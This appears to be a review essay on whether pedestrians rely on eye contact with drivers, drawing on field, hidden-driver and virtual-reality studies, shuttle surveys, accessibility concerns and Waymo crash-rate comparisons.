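In a field experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier, drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who looked them in the eye. Two men and two women tested 2,560 drivers at four crosswalks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*. *Conditions that influence drivers' yielding behaviour*, by Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues, reports that 67.7% of drivers stopped when the pedestrian looked at them, compared with 55.1% otherwise, a difference of about one driver in eight. Drivers also stopped more often for women (65%) than for men (58%).

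Guéguen and his co-authors thought that drivers might take a stare as an order to stop, or that brief eye contact might make drivers friendlier. The four pedestrians knew which condition they were in, so they may have stood or moved a little differently when they were looking at drivers.

Other experiments have had different results. Bourquin and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi, with 960 observations, in which trained pedestrians stepped into the road either looking at the oncoming car or apparently busy with a wallet or a paper. Drivers went more slowly for those who were not looking. The difference was significant at one of the two sites and in the same direction at the other.

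Bourquin's team tested whether head turns by a man with a white cane affected drivers' yielding in Kalamazoo, Michigan. At junctions with traffic lights, an experimenter judged that 60% of turning drivers yielded when the man faced forward and 40% when he kept his face turned towards them. At the entry to a roundabout, the figures were 35% and 29%. Neither difference was significant, but the 20 trials per condition at the lights were too few to reliably detect an effect as small as Guéguen's.

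Guéguen's pedestrians waited on the kerb, whereas those in the 1975 study were already walking into the road, which may explain the opposite results. When someone on the kerb looks at a driver, the driver learns that they want to cross. If the pedestrian is already in the road, the driver can see that anyway, and learns from the look that the pedestrian has noticed the car. The driver may then leave it partly to the pedestrian to avoid a collision, but has to slow down if the pedestrian seems not to have noticed.

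### Close, slow and uncertain

De Winter and Dodou try to reconcile the evidence by arguing that a driver's look has a strong effect while the car is slowing or waiting. It has no effect when the car is far away, they say, and cannot persuade people to cross in front of a car that is driving off. They connect this to an idea from Dey and others that doubt is greatest when a car is too slow to be an obvious threat but still fast enough that it might not stop. Dey and Terken's earlier claim that pedestrians look for eye contact when a car does something unexpected also fits this account.

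The part about distance has the best support. In the video experiment, the driver's gaze began to matter at 20 to 25 metres. Onkhar and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking experiment by Dey and others in which people at a kerb looked at the windscreen when the car was near, even though reflections and a dark cabin made eye contact difficult. As the car came closer, people chose to look for the driver when they could have kept watching the wheels and the road. Some of the effect of distance is still unsurprising, since nobody can respond to a face they cannot see.

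The claim about speed is plausible but largely untested. Pedestrians looked at drivers in 65% of Uttley's car-park encounters. Lee's observers studied faster roads, but they counted looks at the car and looks at the driver together, so their 89% can't be compared with Uttley's figure. The video experiment used only one approach speed, 13 km/h. Onkhar and colleagues expect the effect to shrink or last for less time at higher speeds, which could be tested by repeating the experiment at 30 and 50 km/h.

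Pedestrians in Lee's study could often have been in doubt about why a car was slowing. At the Leeds intersection, 58% of cars slowed for other vehicles and 30% slowed for the pedestrian under observation. A pedestrian who assumed that any slowing car was yielding to her would often have been wrong. Seeing whether the driver was looking at her or at the car in front would have helped her tell. The theory predicts that pedestrians look at drivers more in these cases, but the team did not record whether they did.

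Accident records show that people misread both kinds of cue. De Winter and Dodou cite Habibovic and Davidsson's study of 56 crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists at European intersections. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. Some got the timing wrong, and others wrongly believed that the driver had seen them and would adjust. A clearer view of the driver's face might have corrected that belief, or strengthened it if they imagined eye contact.

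In his dissertation *From sight to insight*, Onkhar (2025) calls eye contact a "should-have". He means that pedestrians can cross without it and that motion is the stronger cue, but that eye contact makes them feel safer and more willing to cross. There is good evidence that it makes them feel safer, at least at close range and low speed. The evidence that it changes how they cross is much weaker, because most people in these experiments pressed a button rather than crossing, and the few who faced a real car set off at about the same time with or without eye contact.

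### Differences between countries

In the video experiment, viewers in Venezuela, the United States, Russia, India and Egypt ranked the 13 videos in almost the same order for how well the driver's look helped them decide. They differed more in how long they held down the key to show they felt safe, which was 33% of the time in the United States and Egypt and 47% in Russia, though some may have misunderstood the task. About 60% of all participants were Venezuelan. Everyone saw the same driver on the same virtual street, so the experiment did not capture local habits.

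Lee's team found that crossing habits differed between the cities. About 39% of pedestrians at the intersection in Leeds and 38% in Athens crossed without stopping first, compared with 3% in Munich. About a fifth of the people questioned in Munich said they had used no cues from the driver, compared with half in the other two cities. Driver cues may matter more in Munich, but the team questioned just 14 people there, so a fifth is about three people.

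Onkhar's dissertation also describes a survey of 3,857 drivers about eye contact between drivers. Their reasons for making or avoiding it fell into 15 categories and varied between cultures. Some drivers avoid eye contact, or pretend not to have seen a nearby car, to get the right of way. The design researcher Donald Norman, whom Onkhar and colleagues quote, described the same tactic in the traffic circles of Mexico City. Once other drivers knew he had seen them, they drove on at full speed and expected him to stop.

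## How do people react to a car with no visible driver?

In the mid-2010s, California required a human operator in the driving seat of every automated test car, so researchers there could not send out an empty car to see how people reacted. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues got round this rule in *Ghost Driver* (2016) by disguising the driver as the seat. Pedestrians met a car that seemed to have nobody at the wheel, while the hidden driver steered and braked. Other teams have since run hidden-driver studies in Mexico and the Netherlands, and in Nottingham to test displays.

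### Dressing the driver as a seat

The Stanford University researchers took the idea from a YouTube prank. They shaped wire mesh into the outline of a car seat, stiffened it with papier-mâché and pulled an ordinary seat cover over it. Around the driver's head they used only black see-through fabric, so he could see to the sides. He wore black clothes and gloves and kept his hands at the bottom of the steering wheel, where people outside could not see them.

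The car was an electric Volkswagen Golf. To make it look automated, the team added a lidar (a laser scanner) to the roof and radars to the front, and put "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers on the bonnet and doors.

The driver first practised the route without the costume, then got used to the costume in a quiet waiting area, and then drove the route in costume when no pedestrians were about. The team knew of no standard for how an automated car should drive. They trained him to accelerate safely but in a way that would draw attention to the car.

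Timing the car's arrival at the crossing was harder. A coordinator watched for people walking towards the crossing and radioed the driver their direction, speed and distance, and whether they were alone. The driver then set off, aiming to arrive just as they were about to cross. One camera filmed from beside the rear-view mirror, two from the roof and a fourth from across the street.

Interviewers then approached the pedestrians and first asked open questions about what had happened and what they had observed about the car. They asked later whether people thought the car was moving on its own and whether they could tell that it had no driver. Asking about the driver first would have given away what there was to notice.

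Sociologists call this kind of study a breaching experiment. The researcher breaks an everyday rule, in this case that a moving car has a driver, and watches how people unaware of the experiment try to put things right. The Stanford team expected some people to search for a driver, stare at where one should be, or try to talk to one.

### Sixty-seven encounters at Stanford

Over three days in the winter of 2015, the team filmed 67 people encountering the car. Forty-nine were at the exit of a campus car park, where drivers have to stop for people on the pavement. The other 18 were at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. The team interviewed 30 people, but the cyclists rode too fast to stop and question.

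Of those 30 people, 24 (80%) said they had noticed that the car had no driver, four were not sure, and two had not noticed. Twenty-six (87%) thought the car was driving itself, so at least two believed this without being sure that the seat was empty, perhaps because of the stickers and sensors.

Most of the 67 people walked in front of the car along what looked like normal paths, and some took photos. Only two (3%) clearly avoided the car by walking around it.

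The two people who walked around the car both did so on the second day, when the driver was less considerate in order to imitate a car that detects pedestrians unreliably. He approached faster, stopped later, and after coming to a full stop, briefly moved forward again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Some people stopped or slowed down, looked repeatedly for a driver, and watched the car's movement for clues. One had waited, started to cross, and stopped again when the car seemed about to go. The two who walked around the car had also looked for a driver to clear up the confusion.

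This fits De Winter and Dodou's view that driver cues matter most when a car is slow or waiting and its next move is unclear. But the support is weak, because a car that lurches forward would make people hesitate even with a visible driver. Rothenbücher and colleagues describe no comparison with a visible driver. They also don't report how many people met the car on each day, so readers can't calculate how often the lurching made people hesitate.

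The missing comparison also weakens the main result. Seven researchers watched the footage together and judged that people crossed normally. Without matching footage of the same car with its driver in view, they could have missed a small change, such as pedestrians waiting an extra half-second at the kerb.

People were mostly forgiving. The only person who seemed upset when the car crept forward said they would have felt much more negative about a human driver who did the same. Of the 13 people who described how the car drove, 12 used positive words such as "safe" and "smooth". But people who enjoyed the encounter may have been more willing to be interviewed. Some interviewees were uneasy, including one who "wanted to make sure that it wasn't going to hit me".

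Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that people coped so well because they often cross without seeing a driver, for example at night. They conclude that most pedestrians will behave normally in front of a driverless car, so designers may not need to replace the driver's gaze with a special signal.

### Longer looks from groups

Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, used the hidden-driver method in the Netherlands, where they observed 130 pedestrians. They included an ordinary car for comparison and found that people behaved differently around the hidden-driver car. Groups looked at the hidden-driver car for longer than lone pedestrians did, but at the ordinary car for less time.

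One possible explanation is that people in a group share the job of watching for ordinary traffic but point out a car with no driver to each other. In that case, the longer looks would come from curiosity rather than doubt about whether to cross. Looking times alone can't distinguish curiosity from doubt.

Li's team also showed videos of hidden-driver cars to 101 people online, and fewer of them believed the car was automated than in the field study. The only significant predictor of this belief was noticing that no driver was visible, which suggests that stickers and sensors cannot convince people without the costume that hides the driver.

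The props still help people notice the empty seat. Moore and others, who published a hidden-driver study in 2019, thought few people would have noticed it without the props. Most of the uninstructed cyclists in Delft never mentioned a missing driver. The 80% at Stanford is a poor guide to how many people would notice on an ordinary street, because the car had large stickers and arrived just as people were about to step out, and the interviews ended by asking about the driver.

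Another limit of hidden-driver studies, which better props would not remove, is that the car brakes, waits and hesitates as its human driver does. The studies can show how people react to a seat that looks empty, but not to the way an automated driving system drives. Researchers also have to keep pedestrians safe around a driver in a costume, which favours slow cars and simple sites.

### A driver who is there but not paying attention

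Lundgren's team, whose dummy steering wheel was mentioned earlier, kept a person in the driving seat and varied what he was doing. The thirteen pedestrians who took part said they were more willing to cross when the apparent driver made eye contact than when he was reading a newspaper or talking on the phone. AlAdawy and colleagues report that many also said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle, because they would have no confirmation that it had detected them.

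Several of the same researchers ran a further experiment with 24 pedestrians in a car park. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) reports that the pedestrians felt significantly less safe with a car posing as automated than with a conventional car. The difference went away when the "automated" car had a light display showing what it was about to do. The researchers call their group's earlier findings and the Stanford results "somewhat contradictory".

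The Swedish and Stanford results contradict each other less than they seem to, partly because the two teams showed people different things. A man reading a newspaper at the wheel of an ordinary-looking car seems dangerous because he should be watching the road. If the driver's seat of a moving car is empty, the car must be driven some other way. Lundgren's participants gave their opinion of driverless vehicles after meeting a car with someone in the driving seat. The teams also measured different things, since the Swedish results cover what people said and felt, while the Stanford team filmed what people did.

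In at least one experiment, people said that they had changed their behaviour around a seemingly self-driving car, but researchers measured no significant change. Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, tested 24 participants on a closed road. A fake driver sat at the wheel while the passenger drove with a joystick. In some of the 20 scenarios the fake driver read a newspaper, and in some the car carried a "self-driving" sign. The smallest gap in which people would cross and the stress they reported did not differ significantly between a car with the sign and an ordinary car. Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?*, report that most of the participants nevertheless said they had acted differently from normal.

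### Similar crossings, very different ratings

Nuñez Velasco's team then ran an experiment at the University of Leeds that measured both crossing behaviour and feelings in 20 people aged 18 to 33. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and stood beside a one-lane street as two cars approached at 30 km/h (19 mph). They could cross between the cars if they felt safe. The gap between the cars was 3.5 or 5.5 seconds. The driver of the second car looked ahead, looked at his phone or was missing. In half the trials this car braked and stopped 2.5 metres short of the participant's path, and in the other half it kept going. Most participants completed 108 trials.

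Afterwards they looked at pictures of the three versions of the car and rated, from 1 to 7, how safe it would be to cross and how able they felt to do it. Higher scores are better. The crossing rates and starting times in the table come from the team's 2019 conference paper, *Interactions with Automated Vehicles*.

| Driver of the second car | Crossed when the car kept going | Average start after the first car had passed | Safety rating | Ability rating |
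|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | 70% | 0.88 s | 5.69 | 5.61 |
| Looking at his phone | 71% | 0.87 s | 3.02 | 4.55 |
| Missing | 70% | 0.82 s | 3.98 | 5.03 |

Everyone crossed when the car yielded. When it kept going, having a driver made almost no difference to how many people crossed, but the length of the gap made a large difference. The odds of crossing (the chance that someone crosses divided by the chance that they don't) were about 12 times lower with the 3.5-second gap than with the longer one. Removing the driver multiplied the odds by 1.24 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.84), which is compatible with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

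Whether the driver was distracted made little difference to when people started. If the car yielded, they started 0.07 seconds later when the driver was on his phone than when he was looking ahead. If it kept going, they started about 0.03 seconds earlier, which was not significant. This may be why Nuñez Velasco and colleagues say in their abstract that people started earlier when the driver was distracted, but say in their results that they started later.

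They also found that people reached the far side with 0.08 seconds less to spare when there was no driver. But that difference disappeared in the trials where the car kept going, the only ones where a smaller margin could have been dangerous.

The ratings varied much more. People rated crossing in front of the driverless car 1.7 points less safe than crossing in front of the attentive driver, a large effect of roughly 1.2 standard deviations. They rated crossing in front of the driver on his phone as even less safe, although Nuñez Velasco and colleagues report that the difference from the driverless car was not significant. These averages are rough because they come from 20 people rating three pictures. If the order is right, though, studies that use a distracted driver to represent a driverless car overstate how unsafe people consider crossing in front of one.

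People's beliefs about the cars may have mattered more than what they saw inside them. Twelve of the 20 people thought the cars were automated, and they started crossing about a quarter of a second later than the other eight, a bigger difference than any the driver caused. But both groups were small and may have differed in other ways.

### Why people cross in front of cars they say they would avoid

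The pictures that Nuñez Velasco's participants rated differed only in the driver. In the crossing trials, participants could also see how far away the car was and whether it was slowing, which gave them most of the information they needed. Someone asked "Would you cross in front of a driverless car?" has to imagine the car's movement, and may well imagine a car that doesn't slow down. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) warn in *It's just another car driving* that people asked about a hypothetical encounter can be wrong about their own attitudes, an error known as hypothetical bias.

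AlAdawy and colleagues point out that even subtle changes in a question's wording affect how people report an experience. A pedestrian who is asked whether she would need confirmation that a car had seen her may start to think that she would. The open questions used at Stanford did not suggest this need, and most of the people who answered them had just crossed safely.

Speed and priority also affected how much risk people faced. At Stanford, most of the pedestrians had priority over a car leaving a car park, and they could watch it stop. People who say they would never cross in front of a driverless car may be thinking of a faster road. They might indeed refuse to cross there, but none of the experiments tested this.

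Rothenbücher and colleagues acknowledge that a Silicon Valley campus is an unusually friendly place for a strange car. People there may know more about automation than most, or be more curious about it. The stickers carried the university's name, which may have reassured them that somebody was responsible for the car. Novelty could have drawn in people who wanted a photo or made others more careful. A single encounter with each person can't show which effect would last.

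People may also have noticed the empty seat too late for it to affect their decision to cross. AlAdawy and colleagues make this point about the Stanford interviews, which took place after the crossing. A pedestrian might start crossing because the car is stopping, see the empty seat when she is halfway across, and truthfully tell the interviewer that she noticed it. Her crossing would not show whether she was willing to walk in front of a driverless car. To find out, researchers would have to record when she first saw the seat and when she started crossing.

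Noticing the driver too late explains less of the virtual-reality result. All 20 participants noticed that the driver varied, and in a separate task they could make him out from an average of 34 metres away. The researchers had removed the car's windows so that reflections could not hide him. With the 3.5-second gap, the second car was about 29 metres away when the road became clear, so many participants could have seen the empty seat before they decided. The researchers still found no sign that the driver mattered more with the short gap than with the long one.

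Of these explanations, the difference between seeing a picture and facing a moving car probably explains the most. The same 20 people gave the low ratings and made the ordinary crossings within an hour, so differences in place, speed or type of person can't explain that result. People can also feel less safe and still cross. Some of the Stanford pedestrians said they kept an eye on the car as they walked in front of it.

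### People who meet real driverless cars

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people who regularly met driverless cars in American cities, as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Most came through a recruitment agency, and nine through an online forum about self-driving cars or its members' contacts. Participants most often described being more cautious around the cars, letting them go first, and waving or gawking at them. Some took advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. Of the cues they exchanged with human drivers, participants mentioned eye contact most often, and they sometimes described it even when the car had no operator.

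These are reactions to real cars from people who have encountered them more than once, which no hidden-driver study can provide. But people were describing them from memory, and some of their stories were about Teslas with driver assistance rather than driverless cars.

By early 2025, controlled comparisons with real driverless cars were still scarce. Nordhoff and colleagues wrote that outdoor experiments up to then had staged the encounters and used cars that only posed as automated. Their own interviews covered real driverless cars but did not measure how people crossed or compare the same car with and without someone in the driving seat. Interviews also cannot show how common each reaction is on the street, because someone who once waved at an empty car and someone who lets every such car go first each count as one person.

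## What is lost when the driver's cues disappear, and for whom?

Some of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed had waved at driverless cars. When a human driver waves a pedestrian across, he acknowledges her by showing that he has seen her, and negotiates with her by offering to let her go first. He is also accountable for what the car does, and having waved makes it hard for him to say afterwards that he never noticed her.

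A car's movement usually shows a pedestrian that she has been detected only when the car yields to her. If it slows early and there is nothing else to slow for, she can be fairly sure that the driver or the software has detected her. But a car with the right of way may keep its speed whether or not it has detected her. If she is standing at the kerb, she can let the car pass either way. If she is walking towards it along a road with no pavement, she badly needs to know whether it has detected her, and a human driver might show her with a nod.

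Road users can also settle who goes first through their movements, as long as at least one of them is still moving, but movement cannot replace a person who is responsible for the car.

### Cars that are standing still

A stationary car gives no motion cue until it sets off, and by then a pedestrian in front of it has little time to react. If a car stops 2 metres short of her path and then pulls away at an ordinary 2 metres per second squared, it reaches her path in 1.4 seconds. Viewers in Onkhar's video experiment took about a third of a second to respond when the car drove off. If she reacts as fast, she has time to walk about 1.5 metres, slightly less than the width of most cars.

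A visible driver can give a pedestrian some warning before the car moves. His hands go to the wheel, or he looks up from his phone and checks the mirror. If he is looking the other way for a gap in the traffic, she knows not to step out.

Pedestrians who cross in front of a stopped car mainly need to know whether it will stay stopped. In a virtual-reality experiment described in *How Do We Study Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019), 31% of crossings in front of a yielding car took place after it had stopped, 18% while it was slowing, and the rest before it began to brake. A driverless taxi looks the same whether it has stopped for the pedestrian, to pick up a rider, or to wait for remote help.

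If a car and a pedestrian have both stopped, each may be waiting for the other to move. The car can claim the right to go first by creeping forward. Without a driver to wave the pedestrian across, offering to let them go first is harder, because the car has already stopped and can yield further only by backing away. Creeping is also ambiguous. Berge and colleagues mention a study in which some pedestrians attributed a car's slow crawl to poor human driving and others to advanced automation.

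Standstills between automated vehicles and other road users go back at least to the mid-2010s. *What externally presented information do VRUs require* (VRUs are vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists), by Merat, Louw and colleagues, mentions one between a Google car and a cyclist, and others on a busy seaside promenade in Sardinia. The Sardinian shuttles could not steer around obstacles, so if a pedestrian stayed put, the onboard operator had to step in. The paper calls these observations anecdotal and doesn't say how often standstills happened. Driverless taxis have since got into similar standoffs with each other.

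People passing a row of parked cars could once treat an empty one as harmless, because a car needed a driver to pull out. Seeing someone in the driver's seat was a warning, especially for cyclists. Now an empty car can pull out too. Berge's cyclists reached about 18 km/h, or 5 metres a second. At that speed, a cyclist 10 metres behind a parked car draws level with it in two seconds. The turn indicator still works without a driver, and it may be the only warning the cyclist gets.

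### Car parks and shared spaces

Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, observed 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in the car park of Leeds railway station. In the 52 encounters where the observers could see the driver, the driver turned to look towards the pedestrian in 42 (81%) and gestured by hand in six (12%). Most of these gestures expressed thanks or showed who should go first. Uttley's team put the rate of hand gestures in Lee's street study at 4% of encounters. Six gestures are too few to give a reliable rate, but Lee's team did expect gestures to be more common in slower traffic.

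Looking towards the driver made no significant difference to whether pedestrians got priority. They went first in 29 of the 43 encounters in which they looked (67%) and in 14 of the 23 in which they didn't (61%). Being in a group helped more. Drivers went first in 13 of 48 encounters with a lone pedestrian and in none of the 18 with a group.

Town planners have also built streets that work somewhat like car parks. These shared spaces have no kerbs, road markings, signs or signals, so that everyone uses the same surface with equal rights. Advocates have often said that pedestrians there must make eye contact with drivers. But TransportXtra's *Eye contact rarely used to negotiate in shared space* reports that research for Britain's Department for Transport observed no cases of negotiation by eye contact. Observers can easily miss a glance, as Lee's team found when they gave up trying to record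 eye contact. Even so, a two-year project should have observed some cases if pedestrians and drivers regularly settled priority this way.

Even in these places, then, few encounters seem to depend on the driver's face. Drivers may still contribute in a way that is harder to count, by visibly watching the people around them. *From Passersby to Placemaking* (Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues, 2026) cites trials in which automated vehicles passing through shared spaces changed how pedestrians behaved, often for the worse. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) points out that most research on replacing driver cues has looked at crossings on ordinary roads. The evidence is therefore thinnest for shared spaces, where a vehicle's movement is least informative.

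### What 664 people wanted to know from a driverless shuttle

Between November 2014 and February 2016, a European project called CityMobil2 ran small automated shuttles at about 10 km/h in La Rochelle in France, Lausanne in Switzerland and Trikala in Greece. Merat and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 664 pedestrians and cyclists who had shared space with the shuttles and had ridden in one at least once. Nearly all the respondents filled it in themselves, although the researchers wrote in a later summary that they had interviewed these people.

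Respondents looked at two photographs of people near a shuttle, one with a marked lane for it and one without. They then rated on a five-point scale how important it was to receive five kinds of information from the shuttle.

| Information about the shuttle | Average rating, no marked lane | Average rating, marked lane |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is turning | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Whether it is stopping | 3.99 | 3.88 |
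| Whether it has detected me | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| Whether it is going to start moving | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| How fast it is going | 3.64 | 3.60 |

The average scores don't support the claim, made in the paper's abstract and repeated in its later summary, that detection is the most important message. Stopping scored slightly higher than detection both with and without a marked lane, as did turning without one. The top four scores are so close that their order means little. Detection was among the clear favourites only in La Rochelle. In Lausanne, people rated everything except speed as important, and in Trikala, which supplied almost half of the sample, they had no significant preference.

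Respondents rated speed lowest overall, perhaps because they could easily see it. The shuttle's movement reveals the higher-rated items late or not at all. But respondents did not have to choose between messages or put up with extra lights and noises, and most people will call most information important under those conditions. The researchers also did not ask how much the same people wanted to know about ordinary cars.

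Without a marked lane, respondents felt less safe, and most thought they had priority over the shuttle. They will be right if the software always gives way, but if it sometimes doesn't, the shuttle has no driver to wave an apology or ask them to move.

### Who answers for an empty car?

In their 2019 summary, Merat and colleagues say that people wanted messages from the shuttles to make up for the absence of an accountable operator. This is the researchers' interpretation, since the published questions covered safety, priority and information, not responsibility. According to a footnote, every shuttle also had a trained operator on board who could intervene, so respondents were not dealing with an empty vehicle, though they may not have thought of that person as a driver.

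The point about accountability is still a good one, and it shows a limit of the messages. A light that confirms detection can acknowledge a pedestrian as a nod does, but it doesn't replace a driver who could lose his licence or go to prison if he then hit her. Drivers who avoid eye contact to get the right of way are dodging a milder form of this responsibility.

People outside a car can also appeal to its driver by shouting, banging on the bonnet or telling him that a child is behind the car. In March 2026 a Waymo with nobody aboard blocked an ambulance in Austin, and a police officer had to get out and talk to the company through the car's speaker. The car took at least another minute to leave, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). That delay would be too long for a pedestrian who needs a car to stop immediately.

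After a crash, the company operating a driverless car may be easier to hold to account than a human driver, who may flee and never be found. The car's cameras have probably also recorded what happened. But the company holds those recordings, and being able to sue it later doesn't help a pedestrian decide whether to step into the road.

### When the person in the car isn't driving

People who see an empty driving seat at least know not to look for a driver. It is worse to see someone in the seat and draw the wrong conclusion. Pedestrians in the Swedish experiments felt uneasy when the apparent driver was asleep or reading, and Nuñez Velasco's participants rated a driver on his phone no safer than an empty seat.

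If an automated driving system is in control, this unease is a false alarm and delays the pedestrian by a few seconds. One of the cyclists Berge and colleagues interviewed wanted cars to show when they were driving themselves, so that seeing distracted people inside would not come as a shock. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An alert passenger in the left-hand seat may smile at a pedestrian, who takes the smile as permission to cross.

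The same sight can also mean different things in different cars. Somebody in the driving seat may be free to play a video game at Level 3 or 4, but should be watching the road at Level 2. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asks how a police officer or pedestrian should interpret the sight of somebody asleep inside (Smith, in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*). As self-driving cars become more common, a distracted person at the wheel will be a weaker sign of danger, and pedestrians who learn to ignore it will also ignore it in cars that still need the driver's attention.

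Sleeping passengers show how hard it is to judge a motionless person's condition. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there. One Los Angeles rider woke to find firefighters opening the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. The calls the article describes came from Waymo's remote staff, not from passers-by who had mistaken a rider for an unconscious driver. The staff knew that the person was a passenger and had already tried to wake him through the speakers.

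Even with a camera inside the car, staff sometimes couldn't tell whether a rider was breathing. Austin dispatchers treat those cases as possible heart attacks, but only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital (TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*). A passer-by has much less information and could reasonably mistake a rider slumped in the left-hand seat of a Cybercab for a driver who had collapsed. If people get used to sleeping riders, they could just as easily walk past an ordinary car whose driver has collapsed.

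### Who loses most?

Among these groups, the loss is best documented for deaf pedestrians. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study by Pecchini and Giuliani in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people tried to secure their right of way by seeking drivers' gaze and using hand gestures to get their attention and make them slow down or stop. In an empty car, nobody can return the look, and a pedestrian can't tell whether the software has interpreted the gesture correctly.

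Deaf people also have more at stake, because they may not hear a car start up behind them. Xu's team cite a survey in which almost half of deaf teenagers had been in a traffic accident, a much higher share than among hearing teenagers. In the team's virtual-reality experiment, the 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants spent longer looking at the automated car than the 16 hearing participants did. The experiment varied the car's displays, some of which helped, but not its driver, so it doesn't measure what people lose when the driver goes.

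A driver could help blind pedestrians, who cannot see eye contact or a wave, by noticing a white cane, waiting longer than usual, and winding down the window to say it was safe to go. A driverless car may be as good or better at noticing and waiting, but the pedestrian has to work out by ear that it has done so. This is difficult with electric cars. Merat and colleagues warn that people might not hear the nearly silent shuttles approach. Many countries now require electric cars to make an artificial sound at low speed, from which pedestrians can tell that a car is near but not what it will do next. A light on the bumper would not help either. In a workshop that Xu's team cite, blind and low-vision people preferred speech.

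People with low vision who can follow a car's movement but can't make out the driver's face probably lose less. Most people with normal sight couldn't read the driver's gaze in AlAdawy's photographs either.

There is almost no evidence about older people and children. Age made no difference to the CityMobil2 ratings, but only about 32 of the 664 respondents were 65 or over, and the analysis put everyone over 44 in one group. Seventeen respondents were under 16, all in Trikala. Nobody in the virtual-reality experiment by Nuñez Velasco's team was older than 33. Both groups may rely more on the driver noticing what they need than on their own ability to read the driver. A driver who sees an old man set off slowly can hold back until he is across, and one who sees a child with a ball can slow down before the child does anything. Software would have to do the same, and the old man would have to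 trust the vehicle to keep waiting.

Cyclists seem to lose little when they pass a moving car, since fewer than a third of the riders in Berge's study mentioned that the driver was missing. Once they knew, many said they felt safer with a driver, and most wanted to be able to tell automated cars from ordinary ones. These proportions are approximate, because the researchers had ChatGPT summarise the interviews and did not count these answers. Cyclists' general beliefs about automated cars may partly replace the driver's cues. In an online study that Berge and colleagues cite, cyclists were more certain that an automated car had detected them, and more inclined to go ahead, when they had been told that its sensors were reliable.

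Drivers of other cars keep more of the cues they already use, because a driverless car still has its indicators, lights and horn. Uttley and colleagues observed 124 encounters between drivers in the Leeds car park. They saw indicators, lights or horns used in 33% of them, and hand gestures in only about 10% of the encounters where they could see the drivers' hands. Sighted adults who cross in a long gap ahead of a moving car probably have the least to lose, because most of them set off before they could have seen a driver.

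## What has happened on streets with driverless taxis?

Waymo alone had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, and its cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. If losing the driver's cues made driverless cars much more dangerous to pedestrians, crash records should show it by now. But crash rates can't separate the effect of the missing driver from everything else that is different about the cars, and they leave out encounters that ended without a collision.

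### Counting only crashes that a person would report

Driverless car companies have to report much smaller collisions to the federal government than drivers report to the police. Until June 2025, they had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers don't report about half of all crashes, including a third of crashes with injuries. Simply comparing the two sets of records would therefore make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

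Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by filtering the companies' reports. They started with 1,692 reports and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a human was driving, and two more with incomplete descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring any damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%), and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver on board. They compared these with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time.

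| Area | Driverless Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

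The 95% confidence interval for the overall result runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Austin had two crashes, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

The 35% for San Francisco probably understates the difference. Waymo drove roughly within the city, but the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and crash rates are generally higher in denser areas. The gap was also wider for crashes with injuries, at 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers. The Phoenix figure may instead overstate the difference, because drivers in Arizona have to report crashes with only $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

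The result for pedestrians is much less certain. Driverless Waymos had one reportable crash with a pedestrian in 50 million miles, and human drivers would have had about four over the same distance. That is a 76% lower rate, but the confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. Waymos had three crashes with cyclists, and human drivers would have had two or three.

Across all companies, 39 of the 736 incidents involved contact with a pedestrian. The filter also removed 33 of these, which the team judged too minor to count. Many probably were trivial, since companies had to report any contact with a pedestrian, however slight.

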